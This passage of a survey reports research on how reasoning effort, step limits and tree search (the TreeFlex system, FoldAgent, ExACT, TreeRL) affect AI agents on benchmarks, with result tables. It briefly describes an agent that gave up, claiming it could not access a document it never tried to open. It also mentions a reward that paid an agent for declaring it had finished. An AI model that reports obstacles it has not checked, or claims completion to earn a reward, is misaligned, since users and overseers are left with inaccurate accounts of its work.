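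A step limit can have the same effect. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave ten models 20 steps to complete tasks on a computer. High effort significantly improved five of them over low effort and made no clear difference to four. It lowered the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 13.5% to 3.0%, as the model got caught in repetitive reasoning and reached the step limit in 91.9% of its failed attempts. Across the ten models, those that reasoned more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.70), but this is poor evidence of the effect of reasoning, because a weak model may write more when it is stuck.

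Reasoning can also replace an action the agent needs to take. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent did better with its reasoning switched off. In one, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the version without reasoning ran code. In another, it settled on an answer and searched for confirmation instead of asking a neutral question. In the third, it concluded that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without trying to open it.

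These failures are not the usual result. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that higher effort improved task completion for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, and that low effort did not reliably save tokens, since failed attempts use tokens too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that thought longer and called tools less often did better, with more than 70% of their tool calls succeeding. Higher effort can also shift an agent's reasoning away from drawing conclusions and towards finding information, checking it and recovering from errors, according to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026).

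A model's average score can rise with more effort even as its results on some tasks get worse. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that the model Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four medium-effort attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Some of these losses may be luck, because a model that solves a question only occasionally can easily fail it four times.

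### TreeFlex: the model navigates, the harness remembers

A long agent session has the same weakness as a long chain of thought, since every failed attempt stays in the context. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, describe a system from Meta that keeps the tree outside the context but lets the model choose where to go in it. One model works in two roles:

1. In the Reflection role, the model sees the task and a short summary of every saved state. It picks one state and writes an instruction for what to do there.
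2. The harness restores that state, including the files if the task is programming, and shows the model only the path that led to it.
3. In the Execution role, the model carries out the instruction with its usual tools. It then saves a new state with a summary, or proposes a solution.
4. Back in the Reflection role, the model approves the solution or picks another state to continue from.

No evaluator scores the states, and no rule fixes the breadth or order of the search. The model can repeatedly return to the newest state, which amounts to depth-first search, or keep starting new branches from the root. Li and colleagues compared TreeFlex with a linear ReAct agent and with FoldAgent, which does subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a report of each. The table gives average success on each kind of task before and after reinforcement learning, for agents that all had a context limit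 of about 32,000 tokens.

| | BrowseComp-Plus, before | After | SWE-bench Verified, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear agent | 36.2% | 41.5% | – | – |
| FoldAgent | 33.1% | 42.8% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| FoldAgent, improved prompt | – | – | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| TreeFlex | 43.6% | 48.8% | 51.1% | 54.9% |

The test used a 4-billion-parameter model and 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require evidence from several documents. The results are fairly good evidence for the tree. TreeFlex led the linear agent by 7.4 points before training and 7.3 after, so training did not create the gap. Extra computation doesn't explain it either. One TreeFlex run wrote about 5,700 tokens and made 30 searches and document reads. Eight runs of the linear agent wrote about 6,600 tokens and made 43 searches and reads, but a vote over them reached only 44.8%. A larger context limit also helped little,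 as a linear agent with a limit of 254,000 tokens scored 42.7%. The gain was largest on questions where the linear agent rarely succeeded. TreeFlex scored 13.4% on the hardest questions and the linear agent 3.9%, while their scores on the easiest were close.

TreeFlex's 11.6-point lead over FoldAgent on SWE-bench is harder to interpret because the two systems had different prompts, tools and training. FoldAgent trained on 217 programming tasks and TreeFlex on 250, because Li and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier attempts had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The prompt mattered most. With its original prompt, the untrained FoldAgent opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 attempts and usually ran out of context. A better prompt raised its score to 49.5%, 1.6 points behind the untrained TreeFlex. Training then lowered FoldAgent's score, apparently because the reward required the agent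 to declare that it had finished and the final test did not.

TreeFlex also took 29 minutes per bug, compared with 6 for the trained FoldAgent. Three FoldAgent attempts would take about 19 minutes, and at least one of them fixed the bug 57.8% of the time. A very good judge could therefore match TreeFlex by choosing among them, though the judges in the previous section closed well under half of gaps like this one. Li and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

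### Putting search results into the weights

A model can learn from the results of a tree search, just as it can learn to imitate its own best-of-n output. Wei and colleagues therefore describe tree search as a way both to solve the problem at hand and to generate training data.

The simplest way to train a model to search is to fine-tune it on successful searches. *ExACT* (2024) did this for web agents. Its tree search achieved a 66% relative improvement over a ReAct agent on 234 classified-ad tasks, but used much more computation. *ExACT* then trained models on the search results, and a model that learned to explore gained more from extra computation than one that learned only to imitate.

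Other methods put the tree inside reinforcement learning. *DeepSearch* (2025) raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 49.5% to 63.0%. The first figure is the model's score before this training, so the gain includes whatever ordinary training would have added. *TreeRL* (2025) uses the tree to give each step its own credit, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives every step in an answer the same credit. It divides a step's credit by √n, where n is the number of finished answers that branch from the step, so that early steps shared by many answers don't dominate. Leaving out this division lowered the average score by 1.9 points.

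This kind of training can reduce how much search helps at run time. Qin and colleagues saw this with their direct Countdown model. Before reinforcement learning, it needed up to 64 samples to find many of its solutions. Afterwards it found most of the same solutions on the first try, solving a little over 40% of the problems. But its answers had become so similar that best-of-n sampling added almost nothing.

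After training, TreeFlex also went back to an earlier state in fewer of its attempts at programming tasks (12.2%, down from 43.0%), and its success rate rose by 3.8 points. The model may have learned to take better first steps, so that it needed to backtrack less often. The saved tree was still useful on the research questions, where TreeFlex kept the same lead over the linear agent. Those questions require documents the agent has not yet read, and training can't teach it what those documents contain.
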